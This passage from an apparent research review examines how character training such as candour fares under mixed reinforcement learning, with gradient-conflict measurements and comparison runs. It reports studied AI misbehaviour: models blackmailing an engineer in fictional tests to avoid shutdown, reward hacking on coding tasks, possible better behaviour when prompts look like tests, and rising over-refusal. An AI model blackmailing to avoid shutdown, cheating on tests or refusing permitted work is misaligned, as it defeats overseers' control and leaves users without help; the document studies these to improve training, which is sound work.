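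This result is weaker evidence about candour. Training closed the smallest part of the gap on the three traits at the top of the table, which are the closest to candour and openness to correction. Their test cases may be harder or their criteria stricter, but stronger opposition from the general objective would produce the same pattern. The averages also suggest that the standard model already showed each trait some of the time, so its sampled replies probably differed enough for the grader's scores to produce updates. A model that almost never names the flaw in a business plan would start with less of this variation.

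The comparison provides limited evidence about interference, for two reasons. The figure of 0.406 comes from the end of a full standard run, so it doesn't show whether standard training had raised or lowered the traits. The paper also doesn't list what the other 95% of the data contained. If it was mostly mathematics and code, it may have done little to weaken the traits. A chat reward that favours agreement would work against them more strongly.

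### The same conversations with a helpfulness reward

Replacing 5% of the data changes both the prompts and the reward, so the gains might have come from the prompts alone. Practice on difficult conversations about medicine or law could improve a model's judgement whatever the grader rewards.

Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained a third model on the same trait conversations, but scored its replies for generic helpfulness and instruction following. They compared it with the standard model on ten representative tests of alignment, health and mental health from outside the trait dataset. The third model did not improve significantly on any of them, and all the q-values (p-values adjusted for the number of tests) were 0.75 or higher. The model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven of the ten.

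This is the paper's most relevant result for mixed training, because only what the grader rewards changes, while the prompts and their share stay fixed. The helpfulness reward didn't teach candour as a by-product, even on prompts written to bring the traits out, so it didn't remove the need for a separate character objective. In the one-step formula, this probably means that the helpfulness gradient on these prompts had little positive overlap with the trait gradient.

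The result doesn't show that the two gradients conflict. If the helpfulness reward had worked against the traits, the scores should have fallen below the standard model's, and the paper reports no such drop. But the reward changed on only 5% of the data, so a mild conflict could have gone undetected.

The experiment also does not cover cases where both graders score the same reply. According to the paper, each trait conversation had either the trait reward or the helpfulness reward.

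### Improvement outside the training conversations

A model could score high on new conversations from the same generator even if its learning were limited to that context. The paper therefore also reports results on 53 other evaluations, which many different researchers had built to measure deception, reward hacking (earning a reward by exploiting flaws in a test), unsafe medical advice and similar failures. The trait model scored higher than the standard model on 44 of them and averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. After correction for multiple testing, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were significant.

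Two further runs kept the 5% share of trait data but restricted its subject matter. One used only health conversations, and that model beat the standard one on 17 of 19 evaluations, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. On coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for honesty in written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Its score on a general misalignment test also rose, from 0.840 to 0.877, but the difference could easily be chance. The other run excluded health and science from the trait data, and the model still made similar gains on health and mental-health tests.

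These traits therefore spread well beyond the prompts used to train them, which is possible only if character in one domain shares weights with character in another. The paper has some independent support for this. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment evaluations, a single underlying factor explained 28.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. However, the correlation between any two evaluations was weak on average, at about 0.11, so a single factor does not control all good behaviour.

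The gain was smaller on data from real traffic, which 16 of the 53 evaluations used. The trait model did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. This may be because the synthetic tests resemble the synthetic training data, because the model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, or because failures are rarer in real traffic, leaving less to improve. A developer who measures candour only on invented business plans will probably see a smaller effect with real users.

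The trait model doesn't seem to have become better at hiding bad behaviour. In three tests, another model checked the reasoning of the trait model and the standard model for misbehaviour, and detected it at least as reliably in the trait model.

The published error bars reflect variation between test samples, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. Small differences between the models could therefore be due to chance in training. The broad pattern is less likely to be due to chance, because it appears in three separate runs with different trait data.

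### The effect on skills and refusals

Interference can also run in the other direction, with character training weakening general skills. The paper found no sign of this on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Standard data only | With 5% trait data | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.715 | 0.762 | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 0.662 | 0.710 | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
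| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.234 | 0.305 | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

A gain of 7.1 points in software engineering from removing a twentieth of the standard data is surprising. Variation between training runs could account for some of the gain, so the result does not establish that character training teaches software engineering. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude only that the traits need not reduce capability.

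The clearest drawback was a rise in refusals. The share of refused requests rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat, from 13.2% to 23.9% across the alignment evaluations, and from 7% to 40% on one evaluation about emotional reliance on the model. Refusing is often the right response in those tests, but it is also an easy way to score well on them. This is a concern for candour, because a model that declines to discuss a bad business plan hasn't told the user what is wrong with it.

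To check whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers compared the models only on prompts that both had answered. The trait model still scored better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average. But seven of the 20 are the trait tests, where the average gain was 0.20. Over the other 13 it was about 0.06, and several differences were close to zero, including −0.003 for deception in the model's reasoning and +0.002 for scheming. Refusals therefore don't explain the improvement on the trait tests, but they may account for much of the improvement on some of the others.

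### What a second share would show

These results don't show how much the traits lost by sharing a run. If a run on trait data alone would have reached 0.62, the mixed model achieved 94% of the possible gain and dilution hardly mattered, but if it would have reached 0.90, the mixed model achieved only 41%. The paper and its five appendices report no trait-only run, no run with a share of trait data other than 0% or 5%, and no task gradients. The traits may still have been rising when the run ended, or they may have levelled off early.

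The percentage also means little without the size of the run, and the paper doesn't report the batch size or the number of trait conversations. Five percent of a large laboratory's run could contain more character prompts than a small developer's entire dataset.

Other laboratory reports from 2026 provide little evidence about the effect of varying the share of character data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a second developer, describes a safety environment whose weight in the data mixture was also 5% and stayed constant throughout. The environment covered single-turn and multi-turn chat, jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tasks with tools. It mixed harmless requests with harmful ones so that the model couldn't score well just by refusing.

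One comparison comes close to a specialist run. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes safety training with checkable rewards for reasoning models, normally mixed with general reasoning data. Removing the general data notably reduced general abilities without a matching improvement in safety. If the general objective had been limiting safety, safety should have improved without it. However, the safety-only model scored 98.29 on the first safety measure, which leaves almost no room for improvement, and candour is unlikely to start so close to its maximum. The method also edits gradients to protect reasoning.

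The only test of a wide range of shares used supervised fine-tuning. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which introduces an intended persona during pretraining, varied the share of safety examples in the later fine-tuning from 0% to 60% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Resistance to jailbreaks improved sharply once any safety examples were included, but only modestly beyond 5%. Scores on tests of the model's broader values hardly changed across the range, because they depended mainly on pretraining.

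That plateau is encouraging for developers planning to use a small share of character data, but it may not hold in reinforcement learning, where a rare trait produces few updates. The flat result for broader values is also a concern, because more examples of one behaviour may strengthen that behaviour but do little for the disposition the developer intended.

In the same work, further training on chemistry teaching material weakened the models' values and their resistance to jailbreaks. Mixing in 5% safety data restored both, even though the rest of the data was unrelated.

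### Anthropic's character training before reinforcement learning

Anthropic has published more about the training that comes before reinforcement learning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated stories about AI systems acting well and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. Training on a large set of these stories and documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not target such scenarios.

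The researchers also fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens of this data worked about as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

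The next question was whether such gains survive reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

1. fine-tuning on generic chat and agent data only;
2. constitution documents, then the same generic data;
3. constitution documents, then high-quality harmlessness conversations;
4. constitution documents, then conversations about the model's own values and beliefs.

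All four versions then went through the same reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, the versions that were more aligned at the start stayed more aligned throughout, both in avoiding bad behaviour and in showing actively admirable behaviour.

The experiment shows that early character training still adds something after later alignment training, and that the later stage doesn't bring every model to the same level. It did not test whether character survives a general training run. The reinforcement learning used only environments that target harmlessness, which the researchers chose because they were the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. Both stages therefore pushed the model in roughly the same direction, so the experiment left out the one-step formula's term for a competing objective. It can't show how several weeks of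 training on mathematics and code would affect the same lead. The post doesn't report task gradients either.

When Anthropic trained a small model with a shortened version of its post-training that focused on alignment data, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and levelled off early. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage, because nearly all the harmlessness data at the time was ordinary chat, while the tests had the model act as an agent with tools. A developer who saw the same curve in a mixed run would probably blame the general objective, but poor coverage could also be the cause.

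They tested this by changing the context around the harmful requests in the harmlessness prompts. Most of the original prompts had little or no system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede the user's message). The researchers left the requests unchanged and added longer, more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that were never useful for the task. Mixing in these versions made the model improve faster on the blackmail scenarios and similar ones. The post's opening summary describes the reduction as substantial, but it is safer to rely on the results section, which describes a small but significant improvement in the rate of learning.

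The equivalent change for candour is easy to make. A developer can present the same flawed business plan as a chat message, a file in a coding project or one of several documents that an agent has to process. If candour stops improving on one kind of prompt, the developer could try this before raising the share of character data.

### Later training with other goals

An important next step for research, according to *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), is to test whether early character training lasts through reinforcement learning on general skills. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) comes closest to answering this question. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing well in fictional scenarios. They trained a second copy on the same number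 of documents about AI systems choosing badly, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

The three models ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. On tests less like the documents, the differences mostly disappeared. The model trained on documents about good choices and the one trained on documents about bad choices scored about the same on five of seven chat evaluations, and the "bad" model behaved better on one of the other two. The three models' average scores on agent tests did not differ significantly.

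This looks like the reversal that Anthropic's test could not have detected, but general training may not have caused it, because stories about other AI systems may never have changed how this model acted as an assistant. Alignment scores also rose during the reinforcement learning on every chat evaluation except the one about blackmail, even though that training did not reward alignment. This is evidence against the idea that training on mathematics and code generally weakens character, although some of the rise may have occurred only because the model got better at reasoning.

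Anthropic trained on documents describing the character Claude itself was supposed to have, then on chat data and for harmlessness. The two laboratories' results differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered, but they suggest that documents may not be an adequate substitute for keeping a character objective in the run.

Experiments with more direct pressure support the same conclusion. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable and useful to developers, then rewarded it for cheating on coding problems. They hoped the documents would stop the cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour. The model did describe reward hacking favourably, even in debate. Yet its misalignment scores after training ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on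 the documents (higher is worse). A similar message in the prompt during reinforcement learning did prevent the wider misbehaviour. The documents had to override an existing association between cheating and bad character, which is harder than teaching something new.

Jagadeesh and colleagues found more durable effects from rewarding traits directly. They fine-tuned their trait model and a model with no reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. Scores on a test of medical advice fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35. On a general misalignment test, the trait model's score fell by only 0.08, while the other model's fell by 0.36. As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so any long run might have given similar protection. Separating the two explanations would require applying the same harmful fine-tuning to a model trained with standard reinforcement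 learning.

A small share of data that works against the intended character can largely undo it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that favoured either a charter of principles or maximum profit. They then fine-tuned the models to assign ships to trade routes, using 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

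The other 98% of the examples gave the model no reason to prefer one motive over another, so the 2% determined which it preferred. Something similar may explain why 5% was enough at OpenAI. If most of a general run neither rewards nor penalises candour, little in it counteracts a small character objective. But a small amount of flattery in the general data would have the same advantage. A developer who has set aside 5% for candour should therefore also look for general prompts, however few, where the reward model scores the agreeable reply higher.

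This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and Baines and colleagues got different results when they switched to reinforcement learning on a Gemma model. Without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8% after GRPO, even though none of the training examples favoured profit. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the profitable ship. In the supervised experiment, too, the models fine-tuned with and without the 2% endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation. Asking a model about its character is therefore a poor way to find out whether later training has undone it, and the developer has to test the model in situations where acting on the trait means giving something up.

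## Measuring conflict between the gradients

Tests of behaviour can show that a trait has weakened but not why, because dilution, signal loss and conflict between the objectives can all produce the same low score. A developer can check whether the general objective conflicts with the trait by comparing the two task gradients. The sampling this requires takes about as much compute as a step or two of training. The result is hard to interpret, because a gradient cosine near zero can come from compatible objectives, from too small a sample, or from objectives that do damage only over many steps.

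### Two checks that need no gradients

Before computing any gradients, the developer should sample a few hundred groups of replies to character prompts, score every reply with both the trait grader and the helpfulness reward model, and calculate the correlation between the two scores within each group. The correlation from a single group of 16 replies is very rough, with a standard error of about 0.26 when the true correlation is zero. Averaging over 200 groups reduces the error to about 0.02.

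For a single prompt, this correlation is a fair estimate of the gradient cosine. The trait and helpfulness gradients average the same directions in weight space, one for each reply, but multiply them by different advantages. Zhu and colleagues showed that whatever the directions have in common cancels out. If the remaining parts are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine equals the correlation between the two rewards. For the four replies to the flawed business plan, that cosine would be −0.97.

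Real replies don't meet that condition exactly, and averaging over many prompts keeps mostly the directions the prompts share, so the correlation can't replace the gradient measurement. A strongly negative correlation still means that the graders prefer different replies, which is worth fixing first.

Lu and Jiang tested how well a related statistic, the covariance between one reward and the combined score, predicts which objective's score will fall. They trained a small Qwen model on prompts with checkable constraints and rewarded constraint following, helpfulness and brevity. For helpfulness, the covariance was negative on 42% of the prompts. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, while constraint following rose by 0.19. The average covariance for helpfulness was very slightly positive, so a developer who looked only at the average would have expected a small gain. The share of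 prompts with a negative value is therefore worth recording too.

A covariance that shows no conflict is weaker evidence than one that shows conflict. In the same researchers' mathematics experiment, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was negative on almost no prompts. Mixing caused most of that fall, since a model trained on accuracy alone finished at 0.535. The covariance describes a single training step, and a run takes hundreds.

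The same scores also show how many groups have no spread in the trait score. With a yes-or-no grader, these are the groups in which every reply got the same mark. Exact ties are rare on a finer scale, so a group counts as flat if its replies' scores differ no more than repeated scores of the same reply do. If a model is candid in 2% of its replies, 400 character prompts leave only about 112 groups with both marks from which to estimate a gradient. If nearly every group is flat, the trait has hardly any gradient for the general objective to conflict with, and the developer should deal with signal loss first.

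### Taking the measurement

1. Freeze a checkpoint, and save the optimiser's running averages along with the weights. One checkpoint describes one moment, so use at least three, from early, midway and late in the run.

2. Sample 16 replies per prompt at the temperature used in training. About 400 character prompts, from every domain where the trait should appear, and 400 general prompts, in the run's own proportions, are a reasonable start.

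3. Score the replies to the character prompts with both graders. Calculate advantages for each reward separately, without adding the rewards first. The general prompts keep their usual rewards.

4. Compute three gradients without updating the model: the character gradient, from the trait advantages; the helpfulness gradient, from the helpfulness advantages on the same replies; and the general gradient, from the general prompts.

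5. Apply the split-batch method described earlier, dividing each set of prompts at random. For gradients a and b with halves a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, estimate the squared length of a as a₁·a₂, and the cosine as

(a₁·b₂ + a₂·b₁) / (2√((a₁·a₂)(b₁·b₂))).

6. Report lengths and cosines for the whole model, then for each module, meaning the attention block and the feed-forward (MLP) block of each layer.

7. Repeat with fresh replies. To get an interval for each cosine, resample the prompts within each half many times and recalculate.

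The 800 prompts produce 12,800 replies, about one and a half times as many as a single step in the large NVIDIA batch described earlier. For a model with 4 billion parameters, each gradient takes 16 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so the developer will probably have to keep some of them outside GPU memory. If a₁·a₂ is near zero or negative, the sample contains too little signal to estimate any cosine, and the measurement has failed.

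The cosine between the trait-reward and helpfulness-reward gradients on the same replies shows whether the rewards themselves conflict. The cosine between the gradients from character prompts and general prompts is the ρ in the one-step formula, and it reflects conflict from any cause.

| Trait and helpfulness rewards on the same replies | Character prompts and general prompts | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
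| Negative | Negative | The graders favour different replies, and the general data weakens the trait. |
| Negative | Near zero | The graders disagree about these replies, which matters mainly if both score them during training. |
| Near zero or positive | Negative | The helpfulness grader is probably not the cause. Other general data may be interfering through shared weights. |
| Near zero | Near zero | There is no conflict to first order. Dilution, signal loss and damage over many steps remain possible. |

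The whole-model inner product is the sum of the module inner products, so a negative value in one module can cancel a positive value in another. Under a plain gradient step, this cancellation leaves the trait unchanged to first order. Conflict within modules becomes a problem when Adam gives the modules different effective learning rates, or when the steps are long enough for curvature to matter.

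A model with 36 layers also has 72 such modules. Even with no conflict anywhere, three or four will probably have a cosine outside its 95% range by chance. The developer should identify suspicious modules on one sample of replies and check them again on another.

### What distorts a cosine

Sampling noise makes a conflict look smaller than it is. Suppose only 10% of each gradient's squared length is signal and the rest is independent noise. The noise adds nothing to the inner product on average, but it lengthens both gradients, so the measured cosine is the true one multiplied by 0.1. A severe conflict of −0.5 would be measured as about −0.05. Averaging many such measurements doesn't help, because each is biased toward zero. With nine times as many prompts, half of the squared length would be signal and the measured cosine would be −0.25. With 81 times as many, it would be −0.45. The split-half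 formula corrects the shrinkage without extra prompts, although a small sample still leaves a wide interval.

When both graders score the same replies, the noise in the two gradients is correlated. This noise biases an ordinary cosine towards the correlation between the rewards instead of towards zero. For example, if the true cosine is 0, the rewards have a correlation of −0.3 and noise makes up 90% of each gradient's squared length, the measured cosine is about −0.27. That value is correct for this batch of replies, but a second batch would move the weights in mostly different directions. The split-half formula removes this error too, because it only multiplies gradients from different prompts.

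Differences between prompts are another source of error. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Cheng, 2026) examines this problem in networks that predict properties of molecules. In one dataset, every molecule had a label for each of 27 kinds of side effect, and the gradient cosines closely matched the correlations between the side effects (r = 0.94). Zhang and Cheng then split up the molecules so that pairs of tasks shared fewer of them. When two tasks shared less than about 30% of their molecules, r fell below 0.25 and was no longer significant. Above 40%, r stayed over 0.65.

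Those thresholds probably don't carry over to language models. In Zhang and Cheng's breakdown, half of the decline came from the side-effect correlations becoming less stable, not from the gradients. Zhang and Cheng also claim that gradients from separate examples carry no information about how two tasks are related. That seems too strong, since two large random samples from one pool of prompts give nearly the same average gradient. Comparing gradients from separate examples is most likely to mislead when the prompts differ in kind. For example, a candour gradient from business plans and a helpfulness gradient from cover letters differ in topic, length and format as well as in what the grader rewards.

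*BPPO* (2026) found that in GRPO, gradients from two correct responses, or from two incorrect ones, were much more alike when both responses answered the same prompt than when they answered different prompts. Scoring the same responses with both graders removes the variation caused by different prompts. This isn't always possible, because a mathematics checker can't score a business plan, but both a checker and a trait grader can score responses to a faulty proof.

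Small cosines are hard to interpret because models have so many weights. Two random directions in a space of 4 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00002, positive or negative. A value of 0.006 looks negligible but is hundreds of times larger. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports values of that size even where the gradients had a real relationship to the direction from the aligned model's weights back to the pretrained ones. The paper proposes using only the 1,000 weights that alignment training changed most. In one module this raised the average value from 0.029 to 0.119, but the paper describes the two measures' correlations as similar, so the larger number is easier to read but no more informative. A developer should compare a cosine with its own interval across repeats, not with a preconceived idea of what counts as large.

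Finally, Adam rescales each entry of the gradient before applying it, so the reversal shown earlier with two weights can happen in a real run. The developer can account for this rescaling by dividing each entry of the general gradient by the square root of Adam's saved running average of squared gradients for that weight, then taking the inner product with the raw character gradient. This predicts the effect of the general data on the trait more accurately, although it leaves out Adam's momentum, which carries earlier gradients into the current step. A more direct test is to copy the model and its optimiser state, take one step on general prompts alone, and measure how the probabilities of some stored candid replies change. These probabilities measure the effect of one small step much more precisely than the trait score does.

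### Published measurements of trait gradients

No one appears to have published the cosine similarity between a helpfulness gradient and either a trait gradient or a safety gradient in a reinforcement learning run, though similar measurements exist.

*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) computes a conflict score for every attention head. The score is (1 − cosine)/2, which is 0 when the safety and utility gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The safety gradient comes only from harmful prompts and the utility gradient from general benchmark questions. This keeps ordinary requests out of the safety gradient, but the score then reflects a large difference in prompts as well as the difference in objectives, which is the problem Zhang and Cheng describe.

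*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses more closely matched data. It compares 400 examples of insecure code with 400 in which the insecure code serves an educational purpose, so the two sets differ mainly in intent, which is close to a difference in character. But it measures gradients from one attention layer for fine-tuning on given answers, and reinforcement learning gradients may well behave differently.

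*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) uses reinforcement learning and balances a helpfulness reward against a harmlessness reward using their gradients. It evaluates the method by the helpfulness and harmlessness of the trained models. A model trained on harmlessness alone refused most prompts and had the highest harmlessness score and the lowest helpfulness score. The two rewards therefore conflict at the extreme, but this result doesn't show how their gradients interact in an ordinary mixed training step. A developer who measures the conflict between candour and helpfulness gradients will have no published figure to compare it with.

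### A near-zero cosine and a large loss

Ding, Xiong and Yang's *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) gives the strongest warning against relying on the whole-model cosine. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with GRPO on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, one after another, with 5,120 examples of each, then returned to mathematics for a shorter final stage.

| Score | After code | After mathematics | After question answering | After creative writing | After more mathematics |
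|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.63 | 66.49 | 59.90 | 57.66 | 66.04 |
| Code | 52.67 | 50.69 | 50.99 | 50.47 | 51.05 |
| Question answering | 60.89 | 60.52 | 62.34 | 62.34 | 62.49 |
| Creative writing | 82.40 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 86.52 | 85.96 |

Mathematics lost almost nine points over the next two stages, mostly during the question-answering stage. Code hardly changed, and question answering and creative writing improved when the model trained on them. The researchers measured the whole-model cosine between mathematics and question answering in a different run, which mixed all four domains in equal amounts. In that run, the cosine stayed close to zero throughout training, and mathematics finished at 64.80, only two points below its specialist. The cosine might have been different during the separate question-answering stage.

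When measured module by module, the gradients for mathematics and question answering conflicted consistently in some attention and MLP modules and agreed consistently in others. Even the clearest values were small, so Ding and colleagues treat them as only a hint that the interference is local.

They next tested whether training on different domains had changed the same neurons. In each layer, they took the 10% of MLP neurons that each specialist run had changed most, and measured the overlap between two specialists as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set. The overlap was below 0.19 for every pair of domains, which means that any two specialists shared less than a third of their most-changed neurons. This was still more than chance, since random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05.

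The domains overlapped much more in the neurons they used. For the 10% of neurons most active on each domain, the overlap between mathematics and question answering was 0.515, meaning about two-thirds of each set was shared. Creative writing overlapped with the other domains by less than 0.3. So a question-answering update can alter neurons that mathematics relies on, even if mathematics training never changed them much. In another run, training on creative writing straight after mathematics did no damage, which fits this explanation.

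Their account of the damage rests on curvature. If later training moves the weights by δ from the point where mathematics training ended, the mathematics loss changes by

g·δ + ½‖δ‖²κ,

where g is the mathematics gradient at that point and κ the average curvature along the path. By the end of the mathematics stage, g should be short, because training has removed most of the slope. The first term is then small at any angle, and the second can decide the outcome. A cosine misses this completely, since it ignores length and curvature alike. A character trait that has levelled off before general training begins would be in the same position.

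The experiments support part of this account, showing that the loss in mathematics was concentrated in a small part of the network. Ding and colleagues selected neurons that were active in both mathematics and question answering, that question-answering training had changed strongly, and that the two domains had pushed in opposite directions. Undoing the question-answering changes in these neurons, 1.3% of the total, recovered 20.4% of the mathematics performance lost during that training, while undoing them in randomly chosen neurons recovered nothing. A larger selection, covering 9.8% of units and including attention, recovered 57.4% and lowered question-answering performance by only 0.13 points.

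The evidence for curvature is less complete, because the formula uses the average curvature over the whole path, which the researchers did not measure. At the end of the mathematics stage, the mathematics loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times more sharply along the selected direction than along random directions built to match it. By the end of question-answering training, the curvature along the selected direction had become negative.

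Recovery took 135 steps of mathematics training, far fewer than the mathematics specialist's 525 but not far below the 180 of the original mathematics stage in this sequence. Most of the improvement came early, which suggests that the later stages had disturbed the skill without erasing it. The final model averaged 66.39 over the four domains, against 65.62 for the mixed run. On a small Phi model, training on question answering lowered the mathematics score by only 0.6 points, and 45 more steps of mathematics restored it. Each result comes from a single training run, so a difference that small could be chance.

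A cosine near zero can also be harmless. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, where the weight changes from different tasks were almost perpendicular, reinforcement learning on one skill raised scores on the other three by 2.3 points on average. If the sample is large enough, a near-zero cosine rules out a strong conflict at that moment, but the developer still has to keep testing the trait as training continues.

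### Following consecutive updates

Single-point measurements may miss damage that builds up over several steps. An alternative is to measure the effects of consecutive steps. The two-update experiment in *One Step, One Lead* is the best test of this idea so far.

The researchers updated a Qwen3-4B checkpoint once on mathematics and then once on chat. They repeated this 32 times from the same checkpoint, using different prompts each time. They kept Adam's running averages between the two updates, as in a real run. To save computation, they updated only the last layer and the output layer, about 2.5% of the weights. They defined damage as how much the chat update raised the loss on fixed answers to mathematics problems that neither update had used.

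Their measure of reversal uses a second set of held-out mathematics answers. For each token, let u be the change in its log-probability after the mathematics update and d the change after the chat update. A token contributes −u × d if u is negative and d is positive, and zero otherwise. The measure is the average contribution over all tokens. For example, if the mathematics update lowers a token's log-probability by 0.03 and the chat update raises it by 0.02, the token contributes 0.0006.

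Conflict strength measured by the whole-model cosine had a correlation of −0.19 with damage, and a module-by-module version had −0.22. Neither differed reliably from zero. The reversal measure had the correlation of 0.40 mentioned earlier, but its interval was wide (0.05 to 0.69), so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. The correlation stayed between 0.35 and 0.49 when any one of the 32 repetitions was left out, so no single repetition produced it. It was 0.59 higher than the correlation for the whole-model cosine, again with a wide interval (0.05 to 1.06).

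The comparison put the cosine at a disadvantage. Each gradient came from only two prompts with four responses each, so sampling noise probably hid most of any real conflict. When all four responses to a mathematics problem got the same reward, the researchers gave each an advantage of 1, whereas standard GRPO would have made no update. Some of the mathematics gradients therefore didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The cosine also ignores the size of the updates, while the reversal measure grows with the size of both updates, so part of the reversal measure's lead may reflect the greater damage done by larger updates. These results justify tracking reversals as well as cosines, but not abandoning a carefully measured cosine.

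Reversals are also visible only after the second update, so the researchers tested how well the first update alone predicts which tokens will rebound. The size of the first fall predicted this slightly better than chance, scoring 0.567 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An estimate based on curvature scored 0.498.

Their training method, OSOL, uses this prediction anyway. At each step, OSOL gives one domain, the focus domain, more weight than the others. It compares the model with its previous checkpoint on new responses from that domain, finds the tokens that have become less probable, and slightly lowers their advantages, with the largest reductions for the tokens whose probability fell most. This makes the next update less likely to reverse the last one.

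On Qwen3-30B-A3B, OSOL averaged 48.2% over mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, compared with 43.0% for GRPO and 45.6% for modular gradient surgery. Most of its lead came from code. Its score on instruction following, the closest of the four to a character objective, was 19.3%, below the untrained model's 21.0%. On Qwen3-8B-Base, OSOL averaged 37.4%, and plain GRPO with a small penalty for moving away from the original model averaged 37.0%. Without that penalty, GRPO averaged 35.1%, and adding only the focus weighting raised this to 36.0%, which accounts for part of OSOL's gain. Keeping the correction but weighting all domains equally lowered the average to 18.2%, which suggests that the method is fragile.

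For a developer who trains character, the measurement is probably more useful than the method. It needs only stored replies and two checkpoints. The developer can store a few hundred candid replies to flawed plans, proofs and programs, and record how their log-probabilities change after each training step. If character-heavy steps regularly raise these log-probabilities and the following steps lower them again, the general objective is undoing the trait, regardless of the cosine similarity between the gradients. The developer can also track uncandid replies as a control, because a change in general style can shift the log-probabilities of both.

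### Does conflict predict the final result?

Even a correctly measured conflict may not predict how a trait turns out. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, trained small supervised models on combinations of tasks. In their most relevant experiment, they trained models on each of three chosen image-classification tasks alongside different sets of one to nineteen other tasks. After every pass through the data, they measured the cosine between the chosen task's gradient and the combined gradient, averaged over 200 batches.

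More conflict went with signs of worse optimisation, such as a loss that curved more sharply around the solution and gradients that varied more between examples. But conflict had almost no relationship to accuracy on new images. For a fish-recognition task, the partner tasks that conflicted with it most produced the highest accuracy. Mueller and colleagues also found that the benefit or harm of joint training appeared early, while the training loss was still far above its final value, and that how well the model eventually fitted its training data couldn't explain it.

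Zhang and Cheng found the opposite on molecules, where gradient similarity predicted the benefit of joint training (r = 0.71). The results may differ because many of their molecules had labels for several tasks, while each of Mueller and colleagues' image tasks had its own pictures. Sampling noise could also have weakened the relationship in the image experiments, since it shrinks each cosine toward zero and averaging 200 of them doesn't correct for that.

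Reinforcement learning on language models is very different from classifying fish. The model writes new responses at every step, so it has less opportunity to memorise particular answers. But the distinction between training performance and performance on new cases applies directly to character. The cosine predicts how the trait reward will change on prompts like those in the sample. Candour could improve on those prompts and still fail to appear in code reviews, or a conflict during training could have no effect that users would notice. A negative cosine is therefore a reason to train the model with and without the suspected data and compare its candour on prompts that neither run has used, but it isn't enough on its own to justify dropping a dataset or adopting a more complicated optimiser.

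## Finding the cause with comparison runs

Testing a suspected conflict takes several training runs. The developer whose mixed run raised candour about bad business plans from 20% to 35%, short of the 80% target, can separate most of the possible explanations with six runs. All six start from the same checkpoint and use the same graders and learning rate.

| Run | Training | What the developer learns |
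|---|---|---|
| Character only | Character prompts with the trait reward | How far the trait can rise without competition |
| General only | General data | What general training does to the trait by itself |
| Mix | 5% character prompts, 95% general data | How the planned recipe performs |
| Swapped reward | The same mix, with a helpfulness reward on the character prompts | Whether the trait reward matters or only the prompts |
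| Two larger shares | Mixes with 10% and 20% character prompts | Whether more character data raises the final level |

The general-only run is worth including even though it contains no character prompts. If candour falls from 20% to 12% in that run, the general data works against it. If candour stays at 20%, that is weaker evidence that the data is harmless, because general training may oppose candour only once the model has become more candid than it was at the start.

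The swapped-reward run is the control Jagadeesh and colleagues used to show that their gains came from the trait reward. If candour rises as much in this run as in the mix, the prompts caused the increase and the trait grader added nothing.

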